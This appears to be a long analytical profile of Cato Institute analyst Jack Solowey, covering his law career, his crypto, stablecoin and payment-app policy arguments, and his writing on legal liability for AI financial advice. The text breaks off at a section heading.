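# Jack Solowey's career: from privacy and cybersecurity law to crypto and AI policy at the Cato Institute

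## Education, law practice and arrival at Cato

Jack Solowey is a lawyer who joined the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, DC, as a policy analyst in 2022. He wrote there about cryptocurrency and financial technology, and from 2023 also about artificial intelligence. Before joining Cato, he advised companies on privacy law and how to respond to hacks. He came to AI through financial regulation, a field with a long body of law on who owes a duty to whom and who is liable for bad advice.

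Cato dates from 1977 and takes its name from *Cato's Letters*, 18th-century essays against excessive government power, according to its job notice *KAP 2026-2027*. Its stated principles are individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace. Solowey worked in its Center for Monetary and Financial Alternatives (CMFA), which studies money, banking and financial regulation. The center objects above all to discretion, where officials decide case by case instead of following a fixed rule. The goal of Alt-M, a Cato site on monetary reform, is to expose the faults of "today's centralized, bureaucratic, and discretionary monetary arrangements" and get alternatives considered, according to the *Center for Monetary and Financial Alternatives* page.

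Solowey's field at the center was fintech (financial technology), software that delivers or changes financial services, such as a payment app or a program that picks investments. Cryptocurrency is one branch of fintech. Reiners (2021), a specialist in financial regulation at Duke University's law school, defines a cryptocurrency as a digital currency secured by cryptography and not backed by a state, and counts Bitcoin as the first. In decentralized finance, or DeFi, programs on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) run trading or lending without a company as intermediary. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US agency that regulates securities markets, brokers and investment advisers, and the extent of its authority over crypto has been disputed for years.

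### Education

Solowey first worked at Cato as a research intern in 2012, a decade before he joined its staff, according to the institute's staff profile, *Jack Solowey*. He received a BA in history, summa cum laude, from the University of Pennsylvania in 2013 and a JD, the standard US law degree, from New York University School of Law in 2019. Both degree dates come from a profile that World Services Group, a network of law, investment banking and accounting firms, published while he was practicing law. A JD normally takes three years, so he probably started in 2016. The bios don't cover the years between college and law school.

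At NYU he was a judicial intern for Justice Robert J. Miller of the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court. He was also managing editor of the *New York University Journal of Law & Liberty* (in print he used the fuller title "Managing Editor of Development"). He won the Flora S. and Jacob L. Newman Prize for a student article, or note, on digital currencies. The law school gives several Newman prizes, and NYU School of Law's *2025 Convocation Awards* (2025) describes the one that matches his as a prize for the graduating student who wrote the most outstanding note in the Journal of Law & Liberty.

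### The note on digital currencies

The winning note is almost certainly Solowey's *Digital Delegation Doctrine* (2019), which the journal printed in its twelfth volume. The bios omit the title, but the author, journal, year and subject all fit. The note is the only sign in the record that Solowey was interested in finance before he joined Cato, and it is already about handing decisions to software.

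The note begins with Bitcoin, whose unidentified inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted electronic payments to rest on cryptographic proof so that nobody would have to trust a bank to carry them out honestly. Solowey treats the need to trust banks as an example of an old problem, which is that an agent may serve someone other than the person it acts for. Company law addresses this through the duties that directors and officers owe to shareholders. The problem also arises in government, because Congress writes laws in general terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details. Solowey asks whether a state-run digital currency could ease the problem in government, as Bitcoin was meant to do in private dealings.

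This currency is a central bank digital currency, or CBDC. Commercial banks already hold accounts at the central bank. Under the simplest CBDC design, every citizen would hold one too, and the central bank would issue money by recording it there as its own liability. The central bank could then stimulate the economy by adding money directly to people's balances ("helicopter money"). It could also charge negative interest, which is hard to do while people can switch to paper cash, which pays zero interest. Solowey expected these new powers to make the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a much bigger political target, since voters would see its decisions on their phones.

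That matters because the Fed's legal footing was already in dispute. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown had argued that the committee that sets US monetary policy is partly unconstitutional. Five of its members are presidents of regional Reserve Banks, whom the US President neither appoints nor can easily dismiss. In 2010 the Supreme Court had rejected an arrangement that put two layers of job protection between the President and an official, and Conti-Brown counted two or even three at the Fed. Daniel Hemel, another legal scholar, replied that the statute's wording on "cause" requires the Fed's governors to tell a dismissed Reserve Bank president the reason but does not limit what that reason can be. Solowey presents both arguments without settling the question.

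Solowey's own contribution is to compare the Supreme Court's nondelegation test with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's definition of an algorithm. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make law, but it may let an agency apply a law that contains what the Court in *J.W. Hampton* (1928) called an "intelligible principle". The Court had not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. Knuth defines an algorithm as a procedure that ends after a limited number of steps, states each step unambiguously, takes inputs, gives outputs, and is simple enough for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. Solowey argues that a statute with those features would pass the *Hampton* test.

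The facts of *Hampton* suit him well. Congress wanted import duties to equal the difference between American and foreign production costs, and it told the President to adjust them accordingly. Say a product costs $10 more to make in the United States than abroad, and the existing duty is $4. The gap is $6; add it to the old duty and the new duty is $10, as Congress intended. (Solowey's own three-step version goes wrong at the end. It adds the gap to the cost difference instead of to the old duty, which here would produce $16. The legal argument survives this, but it is a neat example of how an error can enter when someone turns a policy into a formula.)

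Under the proposal, Congress, or an agency under its instructions, would write monetary policy as code. The program would read measures such as inflation and aggregate demand, and when they crossed set thresholds it would change the interest rate on CBDC accounts or issue new money. Solowey thinks code could carry out either Milton Friedman's rule, under which the money supply grows at a constant rate, or John Taylor's, under which the interest rate responds to conditions by a known formula. If the central bank's staff had less discretion and mainly kept the system running, it would also be harder to call them constitutional officers whom the President must be able to appoint and remove. Congress could add software engineers to its legislative staff, though Solowey jokes about a body that "can hardly pass a budget" legislating in code.

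The comparison with algorithms works best where Congress has one numerical goal, but even in *Hampton*, the Court conceded that the difference in production costs might be hard to determine exactly. Solowey answers that an economist could define a basket of cost factors and measure those. But unless Congress picks the basket, whoever does has some of the discretion that the scheme was supposed to remove. Monetary policy has the same problem on a larger scale, because somebody must choose the measures and thresholds and decide what to do in a crisis that the rule does not cover. Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who managed the US response to the 2008 financial crisis, favored discretion. Solowey cites a summary of their view in a footnote but does not address it.

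He discusses other limits more openly. A policy expert who cannot read code may not notice when a programmer departs from instructions. Fairness, reasonableness and criminal intent cannot be translated into code, and he thinks it would be undesirable to try. Because some interpretation is always needed, he claims only that coded rules would reduce the problem of trust in public institutions, "though probably not" remove it. Three years before he joined the CMFA, his suspicion of official discretion was already close to its outlook.

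### Practice at Hunton Andrews Kurth

After law school, Solowey became an attorney in the global privacy and cybersecurity group of Hunton Andrews Kurth LLP, a commercial law firm with more than 900 lawyers. According to the World Services Group profile, he helped clients comply with the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, a state law that lets Californians find out what personal data a business holds on them, demand its deletion and refuse its sale. He wrote privacy notices for consumers and internal security policies for companies, and worked on the data clauses in companies' contracts with vendors that handle their information. He also assisted with data breaches and did unpaid work that included counseling clients of a legal clinic for the homeless.

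Vault's *Privacy & Data Security* (2024), a guide to legal practice areas, describes the group more fully, although it dates from after Solowey's time there. Junior lawyers drafted many of the group's privacy policies, breach letters, contract clauses, response plans and training materials. The group constantly had to deal with a changing patchwork of state, federal and foreign rules.

If an intruder copies a retail chain's customer database, for example, the company and its lawyers first have to establish what the intruder took and whose data it was, usually with help from outside technical experts. The lawyers then work out where the affected customers live, because notification laws vary by place in which data they cover and how quickly they require notice. Letters to customers and formal notices to regulators go out next. Some regulators will respond with questions, and business partners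 and the press will ask their own. Afterward, the lawyers may rewrite the company's incident response plan.

Little of this experience was in finance. Solowey's bios list a privacy and cybersecurity practice, but no post in a financial services practice or at a fintech company. Vault includes financial institutions and fintech startups among the group's many kinds of clients, but the profile doesn't identify any clients he advised. The job certainly gave him practice in reading new technology rules from the perspective of a company that has to follow them. The vendor agreements also dealt with who bears the loss when a tool that one company supplies to another causes harm, a question he would meet again with AI.

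His bios give no dates for his time at Hunton, which fell between his law degree in 2019 and his move to Cato in 2022.

### Arrival at Cato

The Cato Policy Report (2022), the institute's newsletter, welcomed Solowey in its July/August issue as one of several policy scholars who had arrived "in recent months", which suggests he started in the spring or early summer of 2022. Nicholas Anthony joined the center as a policy analyst around the same time.

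By October, Solowey and Anthony had co-written *Sound Financial Policy* (2022), a handbook of recommendations for the incoming Congress, with Norbert Michel, the center's director; George Selgin, its director emeritus; and Jennifer Schulp, who ran its work on financial regulation. An undated bio from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' organization, *Jack Solowey*, lists his subjects as cryptocurrencies, DeFi and financial technology, but not AI, which Cato's profile includes.

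Solowey was still one of the center's authors when it prepared the next edition, Anthony, Kedia and colleagues' *Sound Financial Policy* (2025), for the Congress that opened in January 2025. He has since left, and the Cato Institute's page for the audio recording *Jennifer Schulp and Jack Solowey on crypto regulation* now lists him as a former policy analyst, without a departure date or later position.

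## Work on cryptocurrency and financial technology

Solowey wrote much of his work on crypto with his CMFA colleague Jennifer Schulp. From 2022 to 2024 they repeatedly asked Congress to base its rules on whether anybody controls a crypto project. They accepted some regulation of projects run by a company or managing group, but wanted very little beyond the law against fraud to apply to programs that run by themselves.

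In their August 2022 briefing paper, Solowey and Schulp wanted to limit the SEC's authority over tokens to those with managers. The rest would be commodities, under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). US courts often use the *Howey* test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, to decide whether a token is a security. As Schulp (2024) explained in testimony to Congress, an asset meets the test if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others. A company share easily meets it. A token is harder to classify if nobody manages the software behind it, because the buyer may not be depending on anyone else's efforts.

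### Exchanges with and without an operator

In 2023 they extended the idea to the places where people trade tokens. Solowey and Schulp (2023) released a working paper in January, and the Cato Institute published the full proposal as a two-part briefing paper in May. In a short version published on the news site CoinDesk on May 10, *We Need Regulatory Clarity to Keep Crypto Exchanges Onshore and DeFi Permissionless*, Solowey and Schulp (2023) warned that unclear rules were driving companies abroad.

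A centralized exchange is a company, such as Coinbase, that usually holds its customers' tokens, matches their orders on its own servers and chooses which tokens to list, so customers have to trust it on matters they can't check. Mt. Gox, the first major bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt after hackers stole more than half a million bitcoin, and FTX collapsed in 2022. Rules for traditional exchanges address the same worries about whether the middleman keeps assets safe, whether trades are visible and whether insiders cheat. Solowey and Schulp call these "intermediary risks" and accept that centralized crypto exchanges have them.

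A decentralized exchange is the DeFi version, run by programs. Traders keep their tokens in their own wallets until they trade. Many of these exchanges have no order book. Instead, users deposit pairs of tokens in a pool, and a formula sets the price. In a common design, the program keeps the product of the two token amounts constant. If a pool holds 100 ether (the token of the Ethereum blockchain) and 200,000 dollar stablecoins, a trader must pay in about 2,020 stablecoins to take out 1 ether.

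Solowey and Schulp argue that rules designed to address the risks of intermediaries are of little use on a pure decentralized exchange. Custody rules would protect little because the exchange doesn't hold traders' assets, and transparency rules would add nothing because the code and every completed trade are already public.

Solowey and Schulp have more difficulty with manipulation. Orders on a blockchain are often visible while they wait for processing. For example, a bot that sees an order for 1 ether could buy first at $2,020, leaving the original buyer to pay $2,061, and then sell its ether back to the exchange's pool for $2,061. Ignoring fees, the bot makes about $41 at the buyer's expense. Solowey and Schulp concede that this "front running" happens, but place the blame on users who exploit public information, not on the exchange. Yet they also write that the relevant question is what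 role the exchange plays in creating the vulnerability, and the pricing formula and public queue clearly play some part.

They also argue that the costs of compulsory safeguards would outweigh the benefits. A duty to appoint a compliance officer, for instance, would bring back the kind of middleman that the software removed. Because anyone can copy open-source code, rogue exchanges could launch at once while law-abiding ones waited for approval. Regulators can also watch the public ledger themselves. These are reasonable points about incentives, but the papers do not estimate the costs or the benefits.

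The second Cato Institute paper proposes compulsory registration for centralized exchanges. An exchange for crypto commodities would register with the CFTC, publish price data and disclose its policies on custody, cybersecurity and fair trading. It would have wide discretion over those policies, and customers would choose the protection they wanted. Exchanges for crypto securities would register with the SEC under an adapted version of Regulation ATS, the 1990s rules that let electronic trading systems operate without becoming full stock exchanges. The existing exchange rules assume investors trade through brokers, while crypto platforms deal directly with the public.

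Decentralized exchanges could register if they wanted to. The draft statute sets five conditions for this status:

- The exchange consists mainly of open-source programs that execute by themselves.
- It does not rely on anyone to hold customers' assets.
- Its transaction history is public.
- No person or unified group has practical control over major changes to it.
- Nobody promises users a service, beyond the code, that the exchange needs in order to work.

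A project that met the technical conditions and was making progress on control and promises would count as "decentralizing" and get its own disclosure option.

Many supposedly leaderless projects have leaders. The CoinDesk article acknowledges that some are open to the charge of "decentralization theater", a criticism that has persisted. Fortune (2026) describes how Polymarket, a prediction market, sends disputes over the outcome of a bet to a vote of token holders. A few large holders often decide the result. Solowey and Schulp's definition would exclude an exchange under that kind of control, at least if the large holders acted as a unified group. But if registration is voluntary, nobody has to check whether an exchange meets the definition before it launches. An exchange could declare itself decentralized, and the first test of that claim might be a lawsuit after customers had lost money.

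Critics also object to how tokens are sorted into commodities and securities. According to the Roosevelt Institute (2024), a progressive think tank, the industry holds that most tokens are commodities because their issuers are decentralized, while critics consider most of them securities. The label matters because the CFTC has limited oversight of commodities, while the SEC regulates securities heavily. Timothy Massad, a former CFTC chair, testified about gaps in crypto regulation at a House hearing on the day the CoinDesk article appeared, and he was still raising the issue two years later (Massad, 2025). Solowey and Schulp call it a misconception that crypto markets are unregulated, and list state money-transmitter laws among the rules that apply. But their own example suggests that these laws fit together badly, since New York required platforms to hold the same tokens they owed customers,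 while Hawaii required them to hold cash.

### The SEC and Coinbase

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, thought the law was already clear. He told crypto companies to "come in and register" and, according to Schulp's testimony, answered complaints of uncertainty by saying that "[n]ot liking the message is not the same thing as not ..." The SEC sued Coinbase for operating as an unregistered exchange. On March 27, 2024, a federal judge in New York let most of the case go ahead but dismissed the claim that Coinbase's wallet software made it a broker, according to the law firm Goodwin's newsletter, *Digital Currency & Blockchain Briefing* (2024).

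Solowey and Schulp responded on April 5 with the Cato Institute's *Crypto, Courts, and Congress*. They noted that it is hard for a defendant to win at this stage, when the judge takes the SEC's allegations as true. They mainly argued that the SEC had imposed a "de facto ban" on crypto. Several large platforms said they had tried to register without success, and the one special-purpose digital asset broker that had registered had apparently not started trading. The required disclosures were also poorly suited to crypto. A software project may have no balance sheet or cash flow to report, while the rules don't require it to disclose how it creates new tokens or who can change its code, which buyers would want to know. Solowey and Schulp argued that the SEC's power to regulate and control securities trading under the 1934 Securities Exchange Act does not include the power to prohibit a whole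 class of it.

"Ban" is a strong word, since Coinbase was still doing business in this market. The complaint about disclosure is better, and Gensler himself had said that some flexibility might be appropriate. But it is an argument for new rules and doesn't show that the old ones didn't apply. Solowey and Schulp seem to accept this, since they ask Congress to write a test for decentralization into law and leave registration voluntary for exchanges that pass it. The SEC, under new leadership, dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025 before it went to trial.

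### Testimony on payment apps

On March 13, 2024, three weeks before that post, Solowey testified alone before a House Financial Services subcommittee. The hearing was about a proposal from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, to supervise companies that handle at least 5 million consumer payments a year through apps and digital wallets. Government examiners would inspect these companies regularly, as they already do at large banks.

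Solowey (2024) asked the Bureau to withdraw the proposal. The Bureau had justified the rule by the market's size and growing importance, without identifying particular dangers in payment apps, and he called this targeting "market success, not market failure". He suggested that Congress amend the law to make clear that "largeness" alone does not justify supervision. If the Bureau went ahead, he argued, it should at least explain which risks would prompt an inspection.

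He also objected to including crypto. The Bureau relied on cases about other laws to read the word "funds" in its 2010 founding statute as covering digital assets. Solowey doubted that the word had that meaning in 2010, a year after the first bitcoin transfer. Above all, he wanted an explicit exemption for self-hosted wallets. These store the secret key that lets people move their own tokens, and the simplest is a piece of paper with the key written on it. The maker of such a wallet neither holds the tokens nor keeps the record of them, so he saw no continuing service for the Bureau to inspect.

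Christopher Odinet, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argued the opposing case at the same hearing (transcript, House Financial Services Committee, *Bureaucratic Overreach or Consumer Protection*, 2024). He said that payment apps add parties and steps to a transaction, which creates more chances of loss through fraud, data breaches or insolvency. He added that technology companies could combine payment records with the data they already held to build detailed profiles of their customers, and that banks doing similar work already faced federal examiners. He also noted that the public was learning how some crypto firms really operated only from their bankruptcies.

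Odinet supplied much of the risk analysis that Solowey found missing from the proposal, although that doesn't excuse the Bureau for leaving it out. Solowey's demand that the Bureau identify risks first is also hard to reconcile with the statute. As he acknowledges in a footnote, the statute provides for supervision to detect and assess risks, and an agency can't always identify a risk before it has looked. His point about self-hosted wallets is stronger, since Odinet's worries mostly concern companies that handle other people's money or data.

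The final rule, which the Bureau published in December 2024, counted only payments in US dollars, which excluded cryptocurrency. It also raised the threshold to 50 million payments a year. Republicans in Congress still wanted to overturn it. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement in Response to Congressional Effort to Overturn Rule* (2025) defended the rule as a way to check that technology companies follow the same rules as banks. In the House debate of April 9, a supporter of repeal complained that the rule lumped together very different products (Congressional Record, 2025). The repeal became law in May 2025. It removed the rule, as Solowey had wished, but did not make his proposed change to the statute.

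### Stablecoins and the Federal Reserve

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The issuer holds the dollars it receives in reserve and promises to redeem each token at that value. In April 2024, Senators Cynthia Lummis and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill to regulate stablecoin issuers. Solowey and Schulp criticized the bill from the states' perspective.

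Under the U.S. dual banking system, a bank can get its charter from a state or from the federal government, and its supervisors depend partly on that choice. In *Lummis-Gillibrand Payment Stablecoin Act Highlights* (2024), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand promised that the act would preserve this system. Solowey and Schulp (2024) replied in *Stablecoin Legislation Must Respect the Dual-Banking System* that the bill put the states under federal control. A state trust company (a firm that holds assets for others but takes no deposits) could issue no more than $10 billion in stablecoins. To issue more, a company would need a depository charter and approval as a national issuer by a majority of the Federal Reserve Board, or four votes on a full board of seven. Even below the limit, the Board could block a state trust company by a two-thirds vote, or five votes on a full board.

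Solowey and Schulp argued that the cap would do harm because a payment token is more useful when more people hold it. They also objected to vague approval standards, such as "benefit to the public". New York and Wyoming had acted when federal agencies were slow to make room for stablecoins. They borrowed a phrase from banking law scholar Arthur Wilmarth, who had called the dual system a "safety valve" against outdated regulation.

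Wilmarth also opposed the bill, but because he thought it far too weak. In *The Lummis-Gillibrand stablecoin bill is misguided and dangerous*, he wanted only federally insured banks to issue stablecoins. More than 20 stablecoins had failed between 2016 and 2022, and he compared the danger to a run on uninsured bank deposits. He thought state freedom had a poor record in this area because several states ran their own deposit insurance schemes in the 1980s and early 1990s, and these collapsed. *Money and Federalism* (2025) likewise credits strong federal oversight with much of the protection that bank depositors now have.

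Solowey returned to the subject in October 2024 with *The Fed Is the Wrong Regulator for Stablecoins* in CoinDesk. The Fed runs FedNow, an instant payment service, and had considered issuing a digital dollar, the subject of his student note. Solowey argued that private stablecoins compete with both, so the Fed would be regulating its rivals. He added that the Fed's expertise was in monetary policy and that it already struggled to supervise banks. He also argued that bank-style rules were wrong for stablecoins, because a bank lends out most of its deposits, while a fully backed issuer keeps the money. He thought the main risk was that the reserves might not exist, and that rules on collateral and disclosure, with penalties for fraud, would deal with it.

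The conflict of interest is real, though how much it would affect decisions is unclear. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, has said that stablecoins could improve payments and extend the dollar's international role, according to GARP (2025), a risk managers' association. He doesn't sound intent on suppressing a competitor, but one governor doesn't decide for the Board.

Solowey's account of the main risk is weaker. In March 2023 Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, had $3.3 billion in uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. USDC fell below a dollar and recovered only after the government rescued the depositors. The money existed, but for a few days nobody knew whether Circle would get it back, and disclosure couldn't have settled that. Strict limits on collateral might have prevented the problem by stopping Circle from keeping so much money in one bank. Solowey's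 scheme allows for such limits and so could address this case, but he says less about them than about his other rules.

### What became law

Congress passed a stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. Garratt (2026), in *Banking on Blockchain*, describes it as the first comprehensive US framework for payment stablecoins, with federal licensing and supervision and ways for several types of institution to enter the market. It requires full reserves and bans interest on the tokens, but provides no deposit insurance, which Henderson, in *Uninsured Digital Dollars*, regards as its defining risk. The act includes the reserve requirement Solowey wanted but much more supervision than he favored, and it omits the insurance Wilmarth sought.

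The states got less than Solowey had asked for. The draft bills kept a $10 billion ceiling, above which a state-based issuer would move into the federal system, according to American Banker's *It's time to stop the anti-stablecoin hysteria and embrace the future*. States must also seek certification for their own regimes. In June 2026, a group of senators asked the Treasury to give states enough time and room to do so, according to Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Leads Colleagues in Urging Treasury to Preserve State Authority* (2026). Lummis and Gillibrand, who wrote the bill that Solowey had called too federal, both signed the request.

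As of mid-2026, Congress had still not enacted a law governing crypto exchanges. The House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, with 78 Democrats in favor, according to Axios' *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill* (2025). The bill divides responsibility for digital assets between regulators. It also allows people to hold their own tokens and exempts certain protocols and software engineers from some requirements, according to Blockworks' *Crypto market structure bill passes US House*. This is close to what Solowey and Schulp wanted, though they proposed voluntary registration for every decentralized exchange, which is broader than an exemption from some requirements. The similarity does not prove that they influenced the bill, since Lummis and Gillibrand had long been promoting a bill that split oversight between the SEC and the CFTC.

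Senate Democrats objected that the House bill protected consumers too little and would help President Trump's crypto businesses. The Senate Banking Committee approved its version 15 to 9 on May 14, 2026, with two Democrats in favor. The Senate then had to reconcile it with a bill from its Agriculture Committee, according to *Slowly, Then All at Once* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cahill. In June, The Block's *What Is the CLARITY Act* (2026) reported that analysts were divided on whether the legislation would become law before the end of the year. Lummis released a revised text in July.

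## First writing on AI: who answers for an AI financial adviser

Solowey's first article on AI appears to be *AI will revolutionise financial advice*, published in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. It ran on IAI TV, the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British organization that publishes philosophy for a general audience. His author page there, like the Federalist Society bio, does not mention AI. In September 2023 he published *Regulators Must Avert Overreach When Targeting AI* in the legal news service Law360, and by April 2024 his Cato Institute staff page listed AI among his subjects.

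The May essay, which the Cato Institute also posted in full, is about who should be responsible for bad investment advice from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers open-ended requests in words. Solowey proposed leaving that question mostly to agency law, the centuries-old rules on when one person acts for another.

### Why registration would fail

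Software gave investment advice before LLMs did. "Robo-advisers" such as Betterment and Wealthfront ask customers a fixed set of questions about their appetite for risk and spread their money across investments based on the answers, using a theory the programmers chose in advance. The companies behind them register as investment advisers, and in 2017 the SEC issued guidance indicating that they owe clients a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in another person's interest.

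An LLM has no built-in investment theory. It can explain the one robo-advisers use, but its training text probably also covered behavioral finance, economic history and much else, and its output depends heavily on the user's prompt. Solowey was also struck by AutoGPT, a program released that March that runs an LLM in a loop. The user sets a goal, and the software writes a ranked list of subtasks, carries them out and revises the list. It can also search the internet and write code.

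Solowey gives three reasons why the SEC could not simply register these systems as it registers robo-advisers. First, an LLM is a general tool, so the user decides on the spot whether it is an investment adviser or a poet. Second, it is hard to tell where one application ends and another begins with AutoGPT. If someone asks an assistant to "help me get my house in order", financial advice could be one subtask, which the software splits further among several copies of a model. Third, capable open-source models would soon be widespread, and trying to register each one in advance would be a game of "whack-a-mole". He accepts that the existing rules would fit better where a company offers an LLM specifically as an adviser.

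The argument about subtasks is the best of these. The argument about numbers is weaker, because registration applies to businesses, not to copies of a program. Rauterberg explains in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025) that an investment adviser is in principle anyone who advises on securities for compensation as a business, so a hobbyist who posts a free model would usually fall outside the definition. There may also be few large sellers to watch. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (2024), Gensler expected thousands of financial firms to build on a handful of underlying models.

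### Agency law and software without a wallet

In agency law, the agent acts for the principal and owes the principal a fiduciary duty. If someone authorizes a broker to sell her car, the broker must be loyal to her, and a sale within that authority binds her. Solowey likes these rules because judges can adapt them to new technology case by case, without a regulator having to license anyone first. This preference is slightly at odds with his crypto work, where he and Schulp complained that unclear rules were driving companies abroad, because a developer who has to guess what a court will find reasonable doesn't have a very clear rule either.

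An obvious obstacle is that under the latest Restatement of agency law, a summary of the common law that US courts often follow, a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal. Solowey replies that the law already treats corporations as persons and that some court decisions have treated computers as agents or something equivalent for certain purposes. He also borrows the example of 19th-century admiralty courts, which let people sue ships, from Samir Chopra and Laurence White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. But a court could seize a ship and sell it to pay the claimant, while a chatbot usually has nothing a court could seize.

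To see how the rules would work, suppose a woman with $50,000 tells a general-purpose chatbot that she will need the money in two years to buy a house. The chatbot suggests putting $40,000 into a few technology stocks. She buys them, they fall 40%, and she loses $16,000.

Solowey would start with what the developer said and did. He treats the developer as the principal, the model as its agent, and the user as an outsider dealing with the agent. If the developer's marketing, or the README file that accompanies published code, would lead a reasonable user to think the model was meant to give investment advice, the developer should probably be liable. If the developer clearly called it an experimental language program and warned against using it for investments, the developer probably shouldn't be. Many real cases would fall between these, such as a company that prints a disclaimer beneath a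 chatbot that readily produces a full portfolio for anyone who asks. Both words and conduct count under Solowey's test, but he doesn't discuss what happens when they conflict.

The developer could still be liable for negligence in training or supervising the model, even if investment advice was outside its authority. The user would have to show that a reasonable developer would have done better, for instance by testing whether the model accounts for when customers need their money back. Solowey wants courts to judge this by what is technically feasible, so they might expect less from a chatbot whose knowledge stops in 2021 than from an AutoGPT with internet access. A developer who followed reasonable industry practice would have a defense, but the maker of "ChaosGPT", a version given the goal of destroying the world, would struggle to find one.

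More unusually, under the proposal the model itself would owe the user a duty. She gave it authority to advise her by asking for a portfolio, and it accepted by replying with a personalized one. It would then owe her loyalty, care, competence and diligence, much as a registered adviser does. In this example the software may well have breached its duty to her, but Solowey concedes that recovering money from it would currently be "fairly impossible". He imagines that an application might one day have its own treasury, perhaps by keeping a cut of the commissions it earns.

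Until then, he points to the principal's right, in some circumstances, to cancel a contract that a disloyal or careless agent made for her. That right doesn't help the woman in the example, because she placed the orders herself. If an AutoGPT had bought the shares through a trading platform, she might have grounds to undo the trades, but Solowey doesn't explain why a seller who knew nothing about the breach should have to return the money.

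If the developer warned her clearly and took reasonable care, she bears the whole $16,000. That may be fair, and Solowey thinks many people will knowingly accept the risks of experimental tools. But the model's fiduciary duty has not reduced her loss. Treating the model as her agent could even leave her owing money in other cases, because a principal is liable for what an agent does within its authority. A user whose AI agent manipulates the market while trading for her might have to compensate the people it harmed.

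Solowey ends with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human interests. He calls a technical solution a "vital necessity" and doesn't claim that law can replace it, but he argues that any account of alignment has to settle who owes what to whom, and what happens when they fail. Liability would give developers a financial reason to take care, which might push the industry in the right direction. He chose investment advice as a "baby step" because society has more experience with regulating finance than with restraining a superintelligence. However, the incentive works only on people who can pay, which may include a careless company but not an anonymous programmer or the software itself.

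### The FAIRR Act

In December 2023, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a much blunter rule in the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, or FAIRR Act. The bill would mostly have directed financial regulators to study AI threats to the markets and close gaps in their rules. It would also have allowed fines of up to three times the usual level for violations involving manipulated media, such as deepfakes.

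Many securities violations require a particular state of mind, and fraud usually requires scienter, roughly an intent to deceive. Section 7 applied to anyone who "directly or indirectly, deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model. If the model's conduct or any outcome of its use broke securities law, the section would deem that person to have had the required state of mind, or to have been negligent if that was the test. It exempted people who took "reasonable steps" to prevent the violation, which could include enforcing written policies designed to prevent it.

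The sponsors wanted to stop firms from blaming AI. Senator Mark Warner's office said in *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond to AI* (2023) that the rule would make anyone who uses an AI model responsible for the model's compliance with securities law. Kennedy, in an announcement that ran in the Minden Press-Herald as *Kennedy, Warner introduce bill to protect American investments from AI manipulation*, proposed modernizing the "intent standard" to hold AI deployers accountable.

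Gensler made a similar case under existing law in his February 2024 speech at Yale. He borrowed three categories of harm from the law professor Robin Feldman and the former SEC commissioner Kara Stein. Programming an algorithm to defraud people is fraud. If the harm was predictable, liability depends on whether the person who deployed the model ignored a foreseeable risk or acted unreasonably. Truly unpredictable harm is harder to judge, and he left some of it to the courts. But he thought most deception would fall into the first two categories. He also thought that people who knowingly deploy a model that learns and changes still have to test it, monitor it and set limits. He mentioned the FAIRR Act only in a footnote, without endorsing it.

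### Solowey's case against the bill

Solowey criticized Section 7 in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review in April 2024. He first relied on the economic idea that the law should assign liability to the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. When a brokerage uses a general-purpose model, that party is probably the brokerage, which has a compliance department and knows what it is using the model for. He thought the same was usually true of an individual user, because a lawyer's advice about one planned activity should cost less than a program to prevent every securities violation that any user might commit.

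The brokerage example is convincing, but the one about individuals compares the wrong costs. The provider's program would cover all its users at once. If 100,000 people each needed $300 of legal advice, they would spend $30 million in total, and a provider could build a lot of safeguards for that. Many users also wouldn't know they needed a lawyer, while a model could warn them. The provider isn't necessarily the cheaper party, since that depends on the number of users and the kind of violation.

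Solowey acknowledged that having one obvious defendant would save courts time and money. But he thought the bad incentives would outweigh this, and quoted the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce. Regulators and private plaintiffs would also go after a rich, well-known AI company even when a user was directly to blame.

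He then compared the bill with the common law. In most of the United States, liability for faulty products covers injuries to people and property but not purely financial losses, which securities violations usually cause. A court might also find that a user who prompted a model into breaking the law had modified it or used it abnormally. Under agency law, which he had recommended a year earlier, a court would consider whether the model had acted within the scope of its "employment". The limit on financial losses is a problem for his own earlier proposal. US courts often apply a similar limit to ordinary negligence claims, so a claim by the woman who lost $16,000 might fail even against a careless developer.

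His last argument was about intent. The Supreme Court requires private plaintiffs in fraud cases under the 1934 Securities Exchange Act to allege that the defendant intended to deceive, manipulate or defraud, but the bill would assume that intent instead of requiring proof. Solowey thought such requirements mattered because they help separate people who could have avoided a harm from people who could not.

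Throughout the article he assumed that the bill was aimed at AI providers. The bill's text is unclear on this. It mentions developers only in a separate clause, which would stop them from disclaiming liability for design defects and implied warranties. The sponsors talked about people who use or deploy AI. A brokerage that gives its clients a chatbot clearly deploys it. The company that built the model might have caused the deployment only "indirectly", but the bill includes that word, so Solowey's worry was reasonable.

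### The defense for reasonable steps

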